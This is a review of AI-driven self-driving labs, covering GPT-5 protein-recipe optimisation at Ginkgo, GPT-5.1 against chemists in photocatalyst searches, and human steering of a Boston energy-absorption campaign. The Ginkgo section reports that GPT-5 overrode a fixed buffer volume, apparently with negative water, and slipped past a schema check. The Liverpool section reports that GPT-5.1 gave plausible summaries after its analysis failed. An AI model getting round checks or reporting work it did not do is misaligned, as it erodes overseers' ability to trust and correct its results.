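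The vessel matters because the lysate uses oxygen to generate energy. A 20-microlitre reaction in a tube has about five times as much surface area for its volume as one in a 384-well plate. The tubes were also shaken, whereas most of the plates sat still under airtight foil. Oxygen can matter as much as the recipe. Olsen and colleagues made 3.7 grams per litre with the baseline recipe in a small reactor fed with pure oxygen. At $1,676 per litre, excluding the reactor and the oxygen, that comes to about $453 per gram, close to GPT-5's result.

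The six recipes that Smith and colleagues highlight performed very differently in tubes and in plates. The letters rank them from cheapest to most expensive in tubes, and the last column combines the cost per litre with the protein made in plates.

| Recipe | Cost per gram, tubes | Grams per litre, tubes | Grams per litre, 384-well plates | Implied cost per gram, 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
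| Baseline | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 | about $6,700 |
| A | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 | about $4,400 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 | 0.33 | about $3,900 |
| C | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 | about $1,800 |
| D | $446 | 2.92 | 0.49 | about $2,700 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 | about $1,700 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 | 0.53 | about $2,400 |

Recipe A, the source of the headline, is the cheapest of the six in tubes and the most expensive in plates. Recipe C makes as much protein as A in tubes and about two and a half times as much in plates. C costs only $8 more per gram in tubes, so it is the better choice for anyone who uses both.

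The two rankings are nearly opposite, so plate results could not identify the best tube recipe among good candidates. Plate results may still be a useful proxy for tubes more generally. All six recipes were retested because they had done well in plates, and comparing such a select group reveals little about the other 28,000. The plate readings for C and E also varied a great deal between copies.

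Retesting in tubes also guarded against the winner's curse, because lucky readings in the plates could not carry over. Choosing the best tube result reintroduces a little of this bias, but the six recipes average $443, which is still more than a third below the baseline.

Automated laboratories run their reactions in plates, so for them C's nearly threefold gain over the baseline in plates may matter more than the 40% saving in tubes. The plate comparison is rougher, because Smith and colleagues estimated the baseline's plate yield from a graph in Olsen's supplement. OpenAI lists sensitivity to oxygen and vessel shape among the limitations of the work.

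### Protein measured as light

Only correctly folded sfGFP glows, so the instrument does not detect incomplete or misfolded protein. That suits a laboratory trying to make working sfGFP. The reading does not show how hard it would be to separate the protein from the lysate.

Each plate carried purified sfGFP at 15 concentrations, with three wells of each. Software used these wells to fit a standard curve for converting fluorescence into grams of sfGFP. Because each plate had its own curve, this would also correct for a fading lamp. Negative controls, which should make no sfGFP, reveal background fluorescence, and positive controls can reveal a bad batch of lysate. An extra reading before incubation confirmed that the robots had added the standards and the lysate.

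One weakness is that the standard wells contained saline in place of GPT-5's reagents. A reagent that made sfGFP glow more brightly would raise the readings from the samples but not the standard curve, so the yield would be overestimated. Diluting every finished reaction with saline reduces this risk. Adding a known amount of sfGFP to the winning recipe would test for this effect directly, but the published methods do not describe such a test.

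The absolute yields are also uncertain, because Ginkgo determined the concentration of its purified sfGFP standard from how much ultraviolet light it absorbed, and other proteins absorb ultraviolet light too. If a tenth of the protein in the standard were something else, every yield would be about 11% too high and the true cost of the best recipe would be $469 per gram. The ranking of recipes would not change, but the comparison with the baseline would, because Olsen and colleagues calibrated their fluorescence scale with radioactive leucine instead.

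sfGFP is also an unusually easy protein to make. Olsen and colleagues found that their recipe, which they had tuned on sfGFP, at first made less of several medical proteins than the older mixture did, and they had to adjust its chemistry. Smith and colleagues tried recipe E on 12 other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, a standard way to separate proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. They give no cost per gram for any of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system.

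### How much of the gain belongs to GPT-5

The largest jump came in round 3, when GPT-5 gained its tools, the extra data and the preprint describing the baseline recipe. The experiments also switched to the new plasmid and improved lysate in that round. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that this makes the gains hard to attribute, and Smith and colleagues credit the jump to all of these changes together. They do not report rerunning the best round 2 recipes with the new plasmid and lysate, which could have separated some of the effects. One plate would have held 78 of these recipes.

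They also do not report making the baseline recipe in their own laboratory. They quote Olsen's yield, so the 27% rise in protein reflects Ginkgo's lysate, plasmid and measurements as well as GPT-5's recipe. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation between tubes was only about 0.3 grams per litre in both laboratories. Differences between laboratories are harder to dismiss. When Olsen and colleagues remade nine older mixtures, one with a published yield of 4.0 grams per litre gave them 1.0, while another went up from 0.7 to 1.1. However, Olsen's own recipe gave yields within about 9% of each other at three sites that had each prepared their own lysate and reagents, so it seems easier to reproduce than most. Making a few tubes of it at Ginkgo would have shown how much of the rise came from GPT-5's recipe.

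There is evidence that GPT-5 contributed. Before anyone gave it the preprint, it had proposed nucleoside monophosphates (a cheaper form of nucleotide), potassium phosphate and ribose, all of which were important in Olsen's recipe. Results improved again in round 4, when people reported no major change to the materials or tools. Some of that improvement could come from testing more recipes, since the best of 4,244 will usually beat the best of 3,211. Recipe A also made more protein than the baseline with less lysate and less DNA, which would be surprising if its reagents were no better.

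GPT-5's explanations for its results are less well supported. It concluded that spermidine, a cheap additive, raises yields, because round 5 recipes containing it made a median of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for the others. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes got spermidine, and those recipes may have been better in other ways. The two recipes that were cheapest in tubes, A and B, contain no spermidine. Smith and colleagues describe the spermidine conclusion and the model's other observations as plausible but say they need further experiments.

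The campaign also did not test a rival method, such as Bayesian optimisation or random search, with the same reagents and number of plates. The 40% can fairly be credited to the whole laboratory, including the staff who fixed the solutions and chose what to retest, but the evidence does not show how much of it was due to GPT-5. OpenAI itself says that people were needed to improve protocols and handle reagents.

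### What the design check could reject

Before a plate could run, its design had to pass a schema, a set of rules that software checks automatically. The rules covered the plate's layout, the standards and controls, the number of copies, the available reagents and the permitted volumes. Enough designs failed that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as the experiment needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that drove the robots, so GPT-5 could choose what went into the experimental wells but not how the laboratory ran or measured them.

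A schema can reject a recipe that is impossible to dispense, but it can't screen out one with no experimental value. In one design, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so the plate contained only glucose and ribose as added reagents. The design passed the schema check, and the robots ran it and detected no protein.

GPT-5 produced another faulty plate by trying to fit more reagents into a well than it could hold. According to Smith and colleagues, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of a base buffer. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* probably describes the same plate, and reports that GPT-5 entered a negative volume of water. A rule that checks only the total volume could miss such an entry. The ingredients in Ginkgo's example design add up to 11,000 nanolitres,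 and 11,600 nanolitres of reagents with −600 nanolitres of water would give the same total.

The accounts also differ on who noticed the problem. Smith and colleagues list it among the flaws they discovered after running the plate, while Scientific American reports that technicians saw it and ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume. The team then tightened the schema. GPT-5 had got around a limit, but there is no sign that it was trying to get a false score. Water costs next to nothing, so a negative amount of it would not have made the recipe look cheaper.

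In the first three rounds, the team also had another language model play a senior scientist and score the quality of designs that had passed. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, when the team dropped the scoring.

Smith and colleagues describe hallucinations as rare because only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws. That count covers only the flawed designs that passed the schema and that somebody later noticed. It leaves out designs the schema rejected, so it measures how well GPT-5 and the schema worked together rather than how often GPT-5 made mistakes.

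## Throughput and discovery: chemists and language models on one catalysis platform

Ginkgo did not test a rival method alongside its own, but chemists at the University of Liverpool compared a language model with human chemists in a study published in July 2026. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and a team of four chemists the same starting data, the same robot and 160 experiments each to find a better catalyst. The chemists found the most active one, but they spent far longer thinking than the model did.

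### Twenty-five ingredients and 912 experiments

The catalysts use light to make hydrogen from water. A semiconductor absorbs the light and releases electrons, and a little platinum helps these electrons turn hydrogen ions into gas. Another ingredient, such as ascorbic acid (vitamin C), gives up electrons to replace those the semiconductor lost.

The robot could choose from 25 ingredients: four suspensions of nanoCOFs (tiny particles of a porous organic semiconductor), 12 inorganic semiconductor powders, three electron donors, three surfactants, a platinum salt, an acid and a base. Each batch had 16 vials, and each vial held 5 mL of liquid, measured out in steps of 0.25 mL, and up to 10 mg of powder. The robot removed the air, sealed the vial and put it under a lamp that imitates sunlight. A gas chromatograph then measured the amount of hydrogen, which was the objective.

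| Phase | Batches | Experiments | Who chose the recipes | Time under the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | 320 | GPT-5.1 | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 21–23 | 48 | GPT-5.1, retesting good recipes | 15 minutes |
| 3a | 10 batches | 160 | Chemists | 15 minutes |
| 3b1 | 24–33 | 160 | GPT-5.1 | 15 minutes |
| 3b2 | 30–33 again | 64 | GPT-5.1, after a rollback | 15 minutes |
| 3c | 24–33 | 160 | GPT-5.1, in a new run with a person monitoring it | 15 minutes |

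These add up to the 912 experiments that Yeow and colleagues report. Their time log lists 320 experiments for the chemists, but ten batches of 16 make 160, and only 160 fits the total.

The chemists and the model both started Phase 3 with the results of the first 23 batches, and the chemists also read the model's reasoning logs. The chemists' catalyst was therefore based partly on the 368 experiments that GPT-5.1 had already chosen, and the comparison is between two ways of continuing the same search.

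### A ceiling on the reading

In Phase 1 some recipes made more hydrogen than the chromatograph's detector could measure. An idealised version of the fault is

y = min(f(x), c)

Here f(x) is the true amount of hydrogen, c is the detector's limit and y is the reading. The group set the limit at 8.75 micromoles per millilitre of gas. If three recipes produced 9, 12 and 18, the detector would read 8.75 for all three. The actual detector's cutoff was probably less abrupt, since at least one reading was slightly above the limit, but readings in that range understated the hydrogen.

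When a measurement has a ceiling, the optimiser cannot rank the recipes above it, and a surrogate model fitted to the readings predicts a flat plateau, so nothing directs the search towards better recipes. Repeating the measurement makes the problem worse, because saturated readings barely vary and so look unusually reliable. The false 180° reading that Möller and colleagues describe drove a search away from good mixtures, whereas a ceiling lets the search reach good mixtures but prevents it from identifying the better ones.

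There is a hint of this in GPT-5.1's summary of batch 15, which said that small changes in platinum and in the surfactant SDS made little difference. Yeow and colleagues list this as a major error, because halving the SDS from 0.5 to 0.25 mL had cut the hydrogen almost in half, to 4–5 micromoles. The hydrogen from the 0.5 mL recipe must therefore have been close to the detector's limit, which may be why changing the platinum seemed to have little effect. With the shorter lamp time, the model's best recipe used 1.25 mL of platinum solution instead of 0.5 mL. That is consistent with this explanation, but platinum may also matter more in a short run.

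People found the problem by looking at the chromatograms, where the hydrogen peak had split in two. GPT-5.1 received only the area of each peak, so it could not have detected the split. The split is already visible in sample 142, which belongs to the ninth batch if the samples are numbered in order, but the fix came after batch 20.

The group cut the time under the lamp from 60 minutes to 15, which raised the highest rate the detector could measure from about 60 to about 240 micromoles per hour, assuming a steady reaction rate. The change was necessary because the chemists' eventual winner made 126 micromoles per hour, about twice the old limit.

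But a shorter run also changes the objective. A catalyst that starts fast and stops working after 20 minutes scores as well as one that lasts, much as early sampling favoured fast reactions in the bromination campaign at Merck. The group told GPT-5.1 that the relative performance of the recipes should stay comparable, and asked it to retest the better ones in three batches, which took 48 experiments.

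A laboratory can reduce the damage without changing the experiment by telling the surrogate model that a saturated reading means "at least 8.75". The model then fits the probability

P(f(x) ≥ c) = 1 − Φ((c − μ(x)) / σ(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the predicted mean and uncertainty. This stops the plateau from looking like a real maximum. It still doesn't reveal which of two saturated recipes is better, so somebody has to dilute the gas, shorten the run or find another detector.

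### 160 experiments each

At the end, the group remade each side's best recipe 15 times, which avoids the winner's curse.

| Search | Average hydrogen, micromoles per hour | Standard deviation | Distinct recipes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists (3a) | 126 | 8 | 88 |
| GPT-5.1, first run (3b2) | 117 | 17 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1, second run (3c) | 103 | 15 | 64 |

The chemists' recipe was 8% more active than the model's first and 22% more active than its second. With 15 repeats of each recipe, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gap is about −1 to 19 micromoles per hour, so the model's first recipe may have been nearly as good. The interval for the larger gap is about 14 to 32, so noise is unlikely to explain it. The chemists' recipe also gave more consistent results. The comparison covers only one team of chemists and two runs of one model, and another team might have done worse.

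The chemists tested more distinct recipes even though they ran most of their first 96 samples in triplicate and used their whole last batch to repeat their top three. They also varied their recipes more deliberately. Their early batches covered all four nanoCOFs and every pair of them, acid and base, more SDS, a different electron donor, and six inorganic powders at up to 5 mg. They tried cysteine with a base because that combination had worked for them with another polymer. When nanoCOF4 turned out better than nanoCOF2, they raised the platinum in nanoCOF4 recipes from 0.5 mL to as much as 2.5 mL.

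GPT-5.1 stayed closer to what had already worked. Yeow and colleagues restarted it 20 times from the end of Phase 2 and collected 320 proposals for the next batch, without running them. In 194 of these, it combined nanoCOF2 with ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS, the ingredients of the best Phase 1 recipe. Only two used the chemists' winning combination, which has nanoCOF4 in place of nanoCOF2, even though the group had instructed the model to look for substantial improvements and not to optimise too narrowly. Some of the repetition was intended, because the group had also instructed the model to repeat experiments to guard against noise. The researchers acknowledge that this used up part of the budget.

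The ranking was reversed for time. The chemists logged 34.65 person-hours of reasoning, compared with about one hour for GPT-5.1, and the model's campaign had roughly twice the throughput. The dates in the log help explain the difference. The chemists spent 18 of their person-hours planning six batches together before running any of them, and the robot then finished all 96 experiments within about three days. They planned the last four batches one at a time, which took until 10 April. The log has no entries from 31 March to 5 April, which was Easter Sunday. The robot therefore had to wait for the chemists, and could run much faster than the average throughput of their campaign.

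The same dates show that the chemists learned from new results only four times before their final batch. GPT-5.1 could revise its plan after every batch, but the chemists still found the better catalyst.

The chemists could also look at the vials. Adding SDS visibly changed the mixture, as the main nanoCOF2 particles grew from about 43 nanometres across to nearly 8 micrometres. This prompted the group to try two related surfactants in the best Phase 1 recipe. Over five repeats each, SDS gave 93 micromoles per hour, one replacement gave 99 and the other, ammonium lauryl sulfate, gave 108. Neither replacement was among the 25 ingredients, so GPT-5.1 could not have found these recipes by searching. The recipe with ammonium lauryl sulfate produced slightly more than the one from the model's second run, although the group measured the two in separate tests.

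### Errors in the model's record

Yeow and colleagues went through GPT-5.1's logs and listed its mistakes.

| Where | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Before batch 1 | The model counted all of the platinum salt as platinum | The error affected every Phase 1 recipe |
| Batch 9 | It lost track of batch 8 and listed finished tests as still to do | Batches 9 and 10 overlapped heavily |
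| Batch 13 | It repeated batch 12 exactly | It moved on in the next batch |
| Batch 15 | It overlooked the harm from too little SDS | It noticed by batch 19 |
| Batch 29 | It confused the best 60-minute recipe with the best 15-minute one | The group rolled the campaign back |
| Batches 30 and 32, rerun | It confused the two recipes again | All of batch 33 used the old amount of platinum |
| Batches 28, 31, 32 and 33, second run | Its data analysis failed | A person restarted each batch |

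Most of these came from the same weakness. GPT-5.1 analysed past results by writing and running code. When the code failed, or the history grew too long for it to track, it still produced a plausible summary and a valid set of recipes. Nothing in the recipes would have made the robot reject them. Batch 13 would have passed every check on volumes and ingredients, but most of its 16 vials were wasted.

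The platinum mistake was even harder to detect, because the robot dispensed exactly what the model asked for and no reading could look wrong. The model counted the platinum salt's whole mass as platinum, when only about 40% of it is. In one recipe from the first batch, the model's method gives a platinum loading of 21% of the nanoCOF's weight, above the 15% recommended in the literature it was using, but the true loading was about 8%. GPT-5.1 made this error in most of the restarts where it attempted the calculation.

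There is no matching list of the chemists' mistakes, so the comparison of errors is lopsided. Their notes describe 1.5 mL of platinum solution with 0.5 mL of nanoCOF4 as a 15% loading, but the stock concentrations give roughly 10 to 12%, depending on the form of the platinum salt. This did no harm because they were varying the volume anyway, though the same could be said of some of GPT-5.1's errors.

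The group could repair the campaign because its software, Opsight, saved a complete copy of the state after each batch. A rollback restores an earlier copy, deletes the later samples and logs, and pauses the run. People can also pause a campaign to add comments, hypotheses or reference files, or duplicate it to see what the model would do next.

A rollback removes a false belief from the record but not its cause. After the confusion in batch 29, the group reran batches 30 to 33 with a new prompt, but the model made the same mistake twice more in those four batches. Both versions ended with the same best recipe. In the last run, a person watched for failed analyses and restarted four of the ten batches, yet that run produced the weakest of the three catalysts. One run can't show that monitoring was useless, but failed analyses were evidently not the only thing limiting the model's performance.

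The robot's own errors were easier to deal with because scales recorded what it had actually dispensed. Of 4,669 doses, 98% were close to the requested amount. Powders accounted for only 143 doses, but 28% of those were off by at least 0.2 mg, which is a full step between permitted amounts and half of a 0.4 mg dose. Opsight passed the measured amounts back to GPT-5.1, so the model could distinguish a poor recipe from one that had been dosed incorrectly, at least when its analysis worked.

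### Good results in simulation

Five months earlier, much the same group had published more encouraging results in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They combined language models with Bayesian optimisation in a program called BORA. The language model proposes the first experiments. BORA then switches between ordinary Bayesian optimisation, proposals from the language model, and a mixture in which the language model picks from the optimiser's suggestions.

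They tested it on a simulated version of an earlier hydrogen experiment with ten ingredients, where the highest possible rate was 28.37 micromoles per hour. Each method had 20 attempts of 150 experiments each.

| Method | Average best after 25 experiments | Average best after 150 | Attempts that found the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0 |
| With o4-mini | 7.5 | 20.2 | 1 |
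| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.3 | 20.7 | 2 |
| With GPT-5 mini | 12.5 | 21.5 | 0 |
| With GPT-5 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 9 |
| With o3 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 4 |

Part of the advantage comes from general knowledge. In the group's original robot experiment, all three available dyes were harmful, and the optimiser had to learn this separately for each one. A chemist would soon suspect dyes as a class, and a language model can do the same. But some of the models also found the group's published paper on this reaction, from which they could learn to avoid dyes and add bases. Plain Bayesian optimisation had neither the general knowledge nor the paper, and it spent its first 50 experiments on random mixtures, most of which made almost no hydrogen.

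These results are consistent with the later laboratory study, because the benchmark compared language models with an optimiser, while the laboratory study compared a language model with chemists. Phase 3 didn't include a Bayesian optimisation run, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten GPT-5.1 or the chemists there. The simulation also returns the right number every time, since it has no detector to saturate. Cissé and colleagues got the best results from language models working alone when the models saw each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas GPT-5.1 had to choose 16 experiments at a time.

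### Shuffling the results

A language model can do well in a search without learning anything from it if its prior chemical knowledge is good enough. To test for this, Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models choose experiments in two kinds of task, altering genes and finding molecules with desired properties. They then repeated the exercise with the true outcomes randomly reassigned among the experiments.

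Suppose recipes A, B and C yield 80%, 20% and 5%. After shuffling, the model might receive yields of 5%, 80% and 20% instead. A method that learns from results should then choose recipes like B and do badly, while one that ignores results will make the same choices as before.

Shuffling made no difference to the language models' performance, and standard methods, including Gaussian processes, consistently outperformed them. Gupta and colleagues describe the models as open-source and instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow written requests. *LLMs for Experiment Design in Scientific Domains*, which has a nearly identical abstract, reports the same finding for both open- and closed-source models. Neither set of tasks involved a laboratory running in a loop, and the finding can't be assumed to apply to GPT-5.1.

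The Liverpool restarts suggest that GPT-5.1 did respond to results rather than relying only on its initial knowledge. When the group restarted it 20 times at the beginning, with its reference files but no data, only two of 320 proposals contained the four ingredients that later won Phase 1. After 23 batches, 194 did.

Copying the current leader is a fairly simple way to use data, though, and a model could do it while misreading much of the rest. Shuffling the earlier results would be a harder test. Opsight could duplicate the campaign at batch 24, shuffle the results up to that point, and compare the new proposals with the old ones without using any chemicals.

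The benchmark is less conclusive on this question, because a language model that ignored every result could still have given BORA its strong start, and some of the later learning could have come from ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

### Experiments per day

Throughput is the easiest measure of an automated laboratory to publish and probably the least informative. In 2020 the Liverpool group's mobile robot ran 688 reactions in eight days, and Chemistry World reported that the final mixtures made hydrogen six times faster than the initial one. Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* (2020) led with speed instead. The robot averaged 86 reactions a day, so a researcher working a thousand times slower would complete one about every 12 days. That is implausibly slow for someone mixing chemicals in vials, so the ratio must include something besides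 the rate of experiments.

Counting experiments gives each one equal weight. The exact repeat in batch 13 adds as much to the count as a batch of new ideas, and a saturated reading adds as much as a good one. Because both sides were limited to 160 experiments, the model's doubled throughput in Phase 3 let it finish sooner but did not help it learn more.

High throughput can help a laboratory by letting it test ideas that would otherwise look too risky. R&D World describes a 2026 project on a reaction that joins fragments of drug-like molecules, in which a system called Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds. The mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who writes from the company's side, credits the scale for the discovery. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had proposed a long-shot additive called TEMPO, and with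 5,000 reactions per cycle the platform could test it alongside everything else. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the project has stronger evidence than its reaction count, because chemists repeated representative reactions by hand and got higher yields for 11 of 14 pairs of starting materials.

### Efficiency against a baseline

An acceleration factor is more useful because it compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result. In the simulated hydrogen search, BORA with GPT-5 mini averaged 12.5 micromoles per hour after 25 experiments, while Bayesian optimisation alone averaged 11.6 after 150, an acceleration factor of at least 6.

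The comparison depends heavily on the number of experiments. After 25 experiments, GPT-5 mini was the best of the five models and GPT-5 shared last place. After 150, GPT-5 was well ahead of GPT-5 mini. A laboratory that can run only 25 experiments should therefore choose differently from one that can run 150, and a single factor is not enough to guide both choices.

It also depends on what the optimiser is compared with. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for light-driven catalysts that tested 107 of 4,500 possible formulations and raised the best yield from 71% to 88%, while random sampling reached 75%. They also describe an earlier benchmark in which Bayesian optimisation was, on average, more efficient than expert chemists and engineers at tuning a palladium-catalysed reaction. Experts are harder to beat than random sampling, which is a weak baseline when many mixtures are inactive,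 but experts vary. Cissé and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of baseline matters, and found that a version of Bayesian optimisation designed for many variables did better than the plain version, though not as well as BORA.

An acceleration factor cannot show whether the objective is flawed. If a study scores both methods with the same saturated detector, the method that reaches the maximum reading first will look more efficient, even if the other has found a catalyst twice as active.

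### Information per cost

A laboratory could instead ask how much each experiment reduces its uncertainty, and divide that by the price. Suppose the surrogate model predicts a recipe's activity with a standard deviation of σ, and the measurement has noise with a standard deviation of e. After n runs of the recipe, the information gained about its true activity, in bits, is

I = ½ log₂(1 + nσ² / e²)

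With σ at 15 micromoles per hour and e at 8, the first run gives about 1.1 bits, the second adds 0.4 and the tenth adds less than 0.1. Repeated runs therefore add less and less to the total, whereas a count of experiments weights them all equally. Batch 13 would have scored low on this measure.

However, the measure depends on which question the experiments are meant to answer. The chemists' last batch repeated three recipes 16 times in total, which added little to knowledge of the 25 ingredients but was a good way to decide which of the three recipes to trust. The measure also requires an accurate value for the noise, e. A saturated detector gives nearly identical readings, so a program that estimates noise from repeats will set e close to zero and calculate that each useless reading provides a great deal of information.

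The chemists spent about 13 minutes reasoning about each experiment. If each vial uses an expensive ingredient or a day of instrument time, those minutes matter little, and the chemists' better recipe is worth the wait. If vials need little money or instrument time, GPT-5.1 could use the time saved to run several more campaigns, and one of them might do better than 126. The hour counted for the model leaves out the work of the people who wrote its instructions, restarted its failed batches and noticed that the detector had saturated. The comparison should include their time too.

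## People who revise the objective while a campaign runs

The Liverpool group shortened its experiments and restarted failed batches, but its objective was hydrogen production throughout. Engineers at Boston University ran one campaign for nearly two years and changed its objective many times. Their laboratory printed small plastic shapes and crushed them to measure how well they absorbed energy. Boston University's *A Self-Driving Lab* explains that a good shape has to be strong enough to absorb an impact, but not so strong that it damages whatever it protects.

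### 25,387 crushed shapes

*Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) reports 25,387 experiments, run at about 50 a day, of which 13,250 gave valid data. Every shape tested was a kind of hollow tube with 11 adjustable features, such as height, wall thickness and twist. A robot arm carried each finished part from one of five 3D printers to a scale and then to a press, which flattened it at 2 millimetres per minute and recorded the force. Bayesian optimisation then chose the next shape and one of seven plastics.

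The main objective was energy-absorbing efficiency. It depends on a threshold stress, σₜ, which is the most pressure the protected object can take:

K = (1 / σₜ) × ∫ σ dε, from ε = 0 to εₜ

Here ε is the strain (the fraction of its height that the part has lost), σ is the stress (force per area) at that strain, and εₜ is the strain at which the stress first passes the threshold. A perfect part would push back at exactly the threshold stress until it was completely flat, and would score 100%. Total energy would be a worse objective, because almost any part absorbs more energy if the press pushes harder.

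The choice of threshold matters a great deal. In a hypothetical example, three parts each hold a steady stress until they have lost 75% of their height, and then become almost solid.

| Part | Steady stress | Efficiency at a threshold of 1 MPa | Efficiency at its own best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.5 MPa | 37.5% | 75% |
| Medium | 1 MPa | 75% | 75% |
| Stiff | 2 MPa | about 0% | 75% |

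With the threshold fixed at 1 MPa, the stiff part scores almost zero because its stress exceeds the threshold immediately. An optimiser would avoid similar designs, even though they would be ideal for protecting a sturdier object.

### Three interventions and a longer list

Snapp and colleagues describe three occasions when people saw a problem and changed the campaign.

| Experiment | What people noticed | What they changed | Best efficiency, before and after |
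|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | Low scores had several different causes | Replaced efficiency at one threshold with each part's best efficiency, and recorded the threshold that gave it | 45% to 55% |
| 15,678 | Many plastic parts had the right mass but the wrong height | Cooled these parts before removal instead of heating them | 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The surrogate model predicted too little for the best parts | Fitted the model only to results near the best part | 70.6% to 75.2% |

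Only the first of these changed the objective, while the second fixed a fault in handling. The printers had been heating their beds to loosen finished parts, and the force of removal could then deform the parts. Any part more than 5% off its target height did not count as valid, so the optimiser was losing results from the stiffer plastics. Those plastics later produced every part that reached 70%.

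The before-and-after figures don't measure how much each change helped, because the best reading so far can't fall as experiments accumulate, and no second laboratory continued with the old settings for comparison. Snapp and colleagues also attribute some of the large jumps to luck. They say they were not running a benchmark and set no rules in advance for when people could intervene.

The first jump, from 45% to 55%, uses the same measure before and after, because the group plotted the new measure for the whole campaign, including the early experiments. If they had kept the old measure for those experiments, the change in definition could have raised the scores by itself, because a part's best efficiency across all thresholds can't be lower than its efficiency at one particular threshold.

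The lead author's thesis, *Discovering tough and impact-resistant structures using a self-driving lab* (Snapp, 2024), contains a fuller log. It lists 23 rules that the software used to choose experiments, in the order the team introduced them. The first three aimed at total energy or energy per gram, and the fourth at the acceleration in a simulated impact. Those four account for 1,808 valid results, compared with 249 for efficiency at one threshold. The published account of a single switch therefore leaves out several earlier revisions. People also picked 730 of the valid experiments, on intuition or to check earlier results.

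The best single reading, 75.2%, came from a shape the team named Palm. On repeats, Palm averaged 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Another shape, Willow, averaged 73.3% over 15 copies. The previous record was 71.8%, for balsa wood. Using Willow's average instead of Palm's best reading removes the winner's curse and reduces the lead from 3.4 points to 1.5. That is still a record, but 73.3% is a more reliable figure than the 75.2% in the paper's abstract.

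### Steering from outside the loop

Snapp and Brown (2023) turned the experience into a general framework in *Driving school for self-driving labs*. People watch a set of plots and adjust the settings while experiments continue, so the laboratory never waits for them. The approval gates on La Agente Óptima, by contrast, required an operator's permission for each block of experiments. At 50 experiments a day, someone approving every Boston experiment would have had to make a decision roughly every half hour, day and night.

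The framework has six settings and four plots. The plots show the score against each condition, the predicted score against the measured one, the score against distance from the latest experiment, and the score against a second property.

| Setting | Sign that it may need changing | Effect on earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Range of conditions | The best results lie at the edge of the range | Still valid, but the new region starts empty |
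| Objective | A second property separates results that the score treats as equal | Every old experiment needs a new score |
| Surrogate model | Predictions miss by more than the measurement noise, or lean one way | Same readings, different predictions |
| Rule for choosing experiments | Predictions are too poor to justify chasing the best one, or new experiments crowd around old ones | None |
| Number of candidates the software considers | Candidates leave gaps, or the calculation takes longer than the experiments | None |
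| Data used to fit the model | The model underrates the best results | Some results leave the fit but stay in the record |

Among mid-campaign changes, a new objective requires the most detailed data from earlier experiments. The Boston team could rescore its early experiments because it had the whole force curve for each part. If it had saved only the efficiency at one threshold, it could not have calculated the best efficiency later, and it could not have retested the parts because the tests had already crushed them.

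Changing the data used to fit the model is easier to undo, but including too much or too little can make the predictions worse. When the model was fitted to all 13,250 valid results, its predictions levelled off near 70%, because a Gaussian process tends to smooth away a narrow peak in a wide region of mediocre results. Fitting it to 4,060 results near the top improved its predictions of high scores, but with only 410 results the predictions got worse again.

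Snapp and Brown think that excluding a result for its location in the search space is easier to justify than excluding it for its score. A real breakthrough is likely to look like an outlier, so software that rejects outliers automatically may discard it. They would still exclude a reading if other evidence showed that the experiment had gone wrong.

### Staff on call

This kind of steering can wait until morning, but a fault that halts the work needs attention overnight. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) gives examples from Berkeley's A-Lab, such as a stuck rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of starting material. A sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

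In the Boston laboratory, a camera photographed the print bed before each print, and the arm scraped off any debris the software detected. The software shut down that printer and notified the operator only after ten failed attempts. It also labelled some designs as unprintable, and people checked those labels later without delaying the next experiment.

These alerts go off when work has stopped or a machine can't start. The heated print beds didn't stop the campaign. Parts came off the printers, failed the height check and were left out of the dataset, and the campaign continued until someone noticed how many were failing. An alarm that tracked the share of recent parts that passed the mass check but failed the height check could have caught this earlier. Cameras don't help much with a badly chosen objective, because every machine will appear to be working normally.

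### Searching over several objectives

In *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* (2025), Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues regard revision as a normal part of materials research and try to automate it. They point to a real campaign for tungsten alloys that can work above 2,000 °C, in which the requirements or the objective changed with every batch. The researchers added ductility tests in the second batch, lowered the required strength from 50 to 40 MPa in the third to favour ductility, and replaced simple filters with a combined score in the fourth.

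The method searches for the objective. Each formulation of the problem puts different weights on the properties, much as a weighted sum does, and the software finds the best alloy for that formulation. A person then compares pairs of these alloys and says which is better, without having to state the weights. An alloy's wins become a score for its formulation, and a Gaussian process uses the scores to pick the next formulation to try.

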